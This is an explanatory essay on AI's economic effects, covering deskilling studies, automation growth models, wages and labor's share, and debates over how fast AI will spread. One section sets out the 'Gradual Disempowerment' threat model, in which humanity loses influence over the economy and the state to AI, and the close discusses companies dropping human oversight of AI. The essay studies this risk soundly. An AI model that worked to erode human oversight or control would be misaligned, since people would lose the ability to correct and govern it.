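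However, the study was observational, and something other than the doctors' skill may have changed. Even with AI, the same centers found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, less than the doctors had found before AI was introduced. Since AI usually raises detection in randomized trials, this suggests that the patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time. The centers carried out about three quarters more examinations in the second period. The result also covers only three months, and it doesn't show whether doctors lost a skill or just paid less attention, which they could correct within days. The study justifies a longer trial with a control group, but it is weak evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

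Experiments give stronger evidence about people who are still learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practice mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with a plain chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems, but did 17 percent worse on an exam without it than students who had practiced without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers more than doubled practice scores and did not significantly harm exam results. In a study by Anthropic researchers in early 2026, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI were not significantly faster, and they scored 50 percent on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67 percent for those who didn't use it.

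Both experiments assigned people to groups at random, so AI caused the difference, at least over the hours or weeks the experiments lasted. The effect depended on how people used AI. The students who got hints and the Go players who studied a program's moves had to think for themselves afterwards, and neither group got worse.

An occupation can also lose skills when too few new workers learn them, even if experienced workers forget nothing. Junior employees learn by doing simpler tasks under people who can correct them. Lambert and Schindler warn that if firms hire fewer juniors, for whatever reason, fewer people will have ten years of experience a decade later. Nobody can measure that loss yet, because the juniors whom firms did not hire in 2023 would still be early in their careers.

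## Whether steady progress could displace people completely

AI has so far taken over parts of many jobs but few whole ones. Noah Smith expects steady progress to change this, even without an intelligence explosion. In his November 2026 post on Noahpinion, he predicts the same for robotics and other physical work, which he thinks the current type of AI can also master. He thinks slowing progress would gain little time, because at half speed AI would reach a threshold in 2037 instead of 2032.

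Smith points to the steady rise of the ECI, but the index doesn't measure human performance, so it can't show when AI would overtake people. His argument about the economy is easier to check because it relies on historical cases.

### Local bursts and national change

Smith doubts that steadily improving AI would make the economy grow steadily, because technologies spread in bursts once they are worth adopting. He writes that each invention creates "a whole bunch of little local Singularities."

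His evidence on electricity comes from *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020), which covers American manufacturing from 1890 to 1940. Sending electricity far was too expensive at first, so factories within about 70 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant had cheap power long before others. The researchers compared industries that needed a lot of power with industries that needed little, both near such plants and elsewhere. Near a plant, output per worker in the industries that needed a lot of power gained an extra 4 percent by 1900 and about 11 percent by 1920, and the lead stayed at that level until 1940.

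When the researchers compared industries regardless of location, the gain appeared only in 1930. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing nationwide rose from 10 to 80 percent between 1900 and 1930. Smith is right that the gains came early where power was cheap, but the country as a whole took a generation to change. An extra 11 percent over thirty years, or about a third of a percent a year, is also slow for a "singularity". Electricity's full effect was probably larger, since the study measures only how far some industries pulled ahead of others.

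Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that electricity created more jobs than it destroyed, though the new jobs paid less on average. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the affected factories had more machinery per worker, more low-skill production workers and fewer craftsmen. But in industries made up of large firms, productivity rose and employment didn't.

AI could spread faster than electricity did, because anyone with an internet connection can buy it at roughly the same price. The bursts would then come at different times mainly because AI becomes good enough at some tasks before others. If it became good enough at many kinds of work within a few years, as Mertens and colleagues' projection for written tasks suggests, many local bursts would happen at once.

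### How weak links delay the gains

The effect on total output also depends on the tasks that machines can't do yet. Economists call such a task a weak link if production requires it. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

Suppose that making a product takes ten tasks in fixed proportions, and that 100 workers do them, ten on each. If machines take over five tasks at no cost and the fifty freed workers move to the other five, each remaining task has twenty workers and output doubles. If machines take over nine tasks, all 100 workers do the last one and output is ten times its old level. In general, if machines do a share *f* of the work, output is

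$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

times what it was. The table shows what happens if *f* rises by 10 percentage points every year.

| Year | Share automated | Output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | |
| 1 | 10% | 1.11 | 11% |
| 3 | 30% | 1.43 | 14% |
| 5 | 50% | 2 | 20% |
| 7 | 70% | 3.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 80% | 5 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 10 | 100% |

The first ten percentage points of automation add 0.11 to output, and the ten points in year nine add 5. Even early on, output in this example grows several times faster than real economies usually do, so actual machines must take over work more slowly or cost more. But the output curve has the same shape at any constant speed of automation.

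The formula reaches infinity in year ten. It solves the growth equation with a returns parameter of 2. Automation that advances linearly can therefore produce a finite-time singularity in output, even if no AI improves itself. In reality, a shortage of energy, materials or machines would limit output first.

Output growth does not surge if automation slows as it nears completion. If machines take over a tenth of the *remaining* human work each year, *f* rises by 10 points in the first year, 9 in the second and about 8 in the third. Output then grows at a constant 11 percent a year.

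The past looks more like this second path. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The increases got smaller, but the share left to people shrank by a fairly steady 1.6 to 1.9 percent a year. These estimates are rough because Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's research tool list the tasks and judge when machines took them over, an approach they call a "heroic measurement."

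The formula also assumes that machines can eventually do every task. If 5 percent of tasks can never be automated, automation can raise output to at most twenty times its old level. After that, output grows only as fast as people get better at those tasks.

For output to rise, freed workers must also be able to move to the remaining tasks. If they can't, each of those tasks has as many workers as before. With 90 percent of the work automated, 90 of the 100 workers would be idle and output would stay the same. If half of the freed workers can move, output rises 5.5-fold instead of tenfold, and 45 workers have nothing to do.

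Fixed proportions are an extreme case, since producers can often use a little more of one task and less of another. Jones and Tonetti allow for some of this substitution and still find that automating one part of the economy brings small gains. Software makes up about 2 percent of US output, and infinite productivity in software would raise total output by less than 1 percent. They put all cognitive work at a third of output, and infinite productivity in it would raise total output by less than a fifth.

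Both results assume the other tasks stay as they were, so they omit what freed workers could do elsewhere. By the same paper's formulas, when machines take over half the tasks in an economy where people had done them all, output rises by 35 percent if the freed workers stay idle and by 170 percent if they move to the remaining tasks.

Rising wages can also be a misleading sign of what is coming. In the example with ten tasks, machines cost nothing, so all the income goes to workers. If everyone can move to the remaining work, wages reach ten times their original level once machines do nine of the tasks. When machines take over the tenth, employers no longer need anyone and wages fall to zero.

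### What economic models assume about the last human tasks

In a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, people and machines don't get better at a given task, and growth comes from machines taking over more tasks. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth is steady and labor keeps a stable share of income. Growth can become explosive if AI fully automates both research and the production of goods.

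Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which machines and people both improve, and automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at comparable tasks. Most of the benefit of automation came from moving tasks to these faster-improving machines. If machines had been confined to the tasks they did in 1950, at least 87 percent of the later growth in productivity would have been lost.

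The simulations have three possible endings: people always keep 3 percent of tasks, machines eventually do everything, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. In the middle path, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

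The numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation has been half as fast as estimated, the machines' measured advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues instead that the forecasts are too low. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes.

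In a 2024 model, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity, and machines become able to do increasingly complex ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can fall even earlier if machines displace workers faster than the economy can build the capital they need in new jobs.

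Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. In the model, machines take over all the work that growth depends on, while people may keep some of the work that is useful but not essential to growth. Wages can stay above zero, but they can't exceed the cost of having computers do the same work.

| Model | Human tasks in the end | Growth | Wages | Labor's share of income |
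|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion, Jones and Jones, steady automation | Ever fewer, but never none | Steady | Rise with output | Stable |
| Jones and Tonetti, some tasks always human | 3 percent | Speeds up, then falls to the pace at which people improve | Rise with output | Approaches 100 percent |
| Jones and Tonetti, full automation | None | Explosive | Limited by the cost of machines | Falls to zero |
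| Korinek and Suh, limited complexity | None | Depends on capital | May rise first, then collapse | Falls to zero |
| Restrepo | Only inessential work | Follows computing power | Limited by the cost of computing | Falls to zero |

The models give different results for labor's share of income because they differ on whether machines can eventually do every essential task. If some essential tasks always require people, labor becomes the scarcest input and eventually receives nearly all income. Otherwise, nearly all income goes to the owners of machines. Present data can't show which assumption is right because they come from an economy that still needs people for many tasks.

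Smith expects plentiful, high-paying jobs even alongside vastly superhuman AI, according to Liron Shapira, a podcaster who disagrees with him, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* Smith's reason is comparative advantage. Suppose a computer can either do $100 worth of research or translate ten pages in an hour. As long as there is enough research to keep every computer busy, each page a computer translates costs $10 in lost research. A person who translates only five pages an hour can then earn up to $50 an hour.

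This protection lasts only while computing power is scarce. If computers become so plentiful that an extra hour of computing costs $2, translating a page by computer costs 20 cents, and the translator can charge no more than $1 an hour. Smith and Restrepo rely on the same mechanism, and whether it leads to a good wage or a very low one depends on how much an hour of computing is still worth.

### Losing influence without a sudden jump

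Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that steady AI progress could lead humanity to lose not only wages but also its influence over the economy, culture and the state. Their argument doesn't require a jump in capability or an AI system that sets out to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, and about 60 percent goes to pay for labor. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work, companies would have less reason to serve people who could no longer pay.

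Governments also need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate people or listen to them. With automated police and surveillance, it could also stop protests before they grew.

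The harm that culture can do has been limited because ideas need living people to spread them. A belief that ruins the community that holds it tends to disappear with that community. Ideas that AI systems create and pass on to each other would not face this limit.

A remedy in one area can do damage in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can afford what they need, but they come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Competition makes it hard to limit the use of AI, because a company or country that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. People also have less reason to learn skills they expect AI to take over, which makes that outcome more likely.

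In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state acts. In the extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. The paper proposes ways to detect the process early, such as measuring AI's share of economic output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

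Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them and organize against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. He expects serious conflict between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people who have lost out to it. Expectations of very powerful AI could by themselves cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity," before such AI exists.

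These examples make it unlikely that people would lose power without resisting, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. The machine breakers failed to stop the machines, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Success may depend on timing, because a strike works only while employers need the strikers. People therefore have the most power to protect their position before machines take over the last essential tasks.

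Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control over AI and the economy. If a large region kept people in charge and prospered, disempowerment would not be the "global and permanent" outcome that Kulveit and colleagues expect. They would answer that such a region would fall behind its rivals. Nobody has measured how far a country would fall behind by keeping people in charge, and if the gap is small, their argument is much weaker.

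The comparison with oil states also has a weakness. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so income from outside the tax system doesn't necessarily make a government ignore its citizens. However, Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, whereas a fully automated state would not.

The economic part of the argument also requires machines to do nearly everything. If some essential work always needed people, as in one of Jones and Tonetti's scenarios, workers as a whole would keep their income and bargaining power. But if only a few people could do that work, everyone else would gain little from it.

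### Reasons to expect people to keep most work

Robin Hanson questions on Overcoming Bias whether AI's progress in mathematics and programming will carry over to other work. He compares AI to a nation that teaches its people mainly mathematics. People who learn mathematics well tend to learn other hard subjects well, so picking the best mathematics students for important jobs might work. But the nation wouldn't get rich by selling mathematical advice, because the world needs little of it and mathematical skill adds little to most other professions.

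The answer depends on whether intelligence consists of a few general ways of learning or many separate abilities. Hanson bets that smarter people mostly have better brains that apply the same large stock of inherited methods faster and more reliably. If so, excelling at mathematics would not help an AI system learn most other jobs much faster. He therefore thinks even an intelligence explosion in mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through the economy.

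He adds that AI has made little headway in most other jobs. Even in programming, total pay (the number of workers times their wages) hasn't noticeably risen, though he thinks it would have if AI made programmers much more productive. That test works only if customers buy a lot more software when it gets cheaper. If they need only so many programs, higher productivity can reduce programmers' total pay. A reader of his post objected that useful coding agents are so new that companies haven't yet completed a full cycle of pay reviews and hiring plans.

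The MIT study of written tasks counts against Hanson's view, because models improved at tasks from many occupations at about the same time. But those tasks came with all the necessary information, so the study doesn't show that AI can learn whole jobs. Having to learn separate abilities would also delay AI less if developers could train it for hundreds of occupations at once.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. They expect adoption to take decades because companies have to change how they work and, in medicine and other risky fields, also show that a system is safe. Most American firms still reported not using AI in 2026, which is consistent with slow adoption.

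People often cite electrification as a precedent for such delays, but Fiszbein and colleagues found that factories reorganized within ten years where power was cheap. They argue that the main obstacle was the price and supply of electricity rather than the need to reorganize. AI is already cheap and widely available, but safety rules and legal liability, which mattered less for a factory replacing its steam engine, could still delay it.

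Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far surpass people at most real work. In a July 2026 Noahpinion post, Smith quotes their argument that many outcomes are partly random, so nobody can predict them well, and that people already predict them nearly as well as possible. They predict, for instance, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections. Smith takes this possibility seriously and recalls his own earlier suggestion that AI may never be much better than a thoughtful person at recommending a film.

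This would limit how far machines can outperform people, but it wouldn't protect anyone's job from a cheaper machine. Smith made the related point in July that the number of human minds depends on the birth rate, while companies can add artificial ones by building more data centers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain supervisors of AI. As AI does more of the work, people will spend more of their time telling it what to do and checking the results, much as factory workers went from lifting loads to operating machines. They think companies will want this control because unpredictable systems are bad for business. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to give up this control, since human oversight takes time and money that competitors can save.

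Each view probably fits some industries better than others. An airline loses a great deal if an unsupervised system causes a crash, while an advertiser loses little if one slogan in a thousand is bad. Human supervision helps only while people correct more mistakes than they add, and people who played chess alongside programs eventually lost that advantage. A law can still reserve the job for people after that point, but output can then grow no faster than they can check it.
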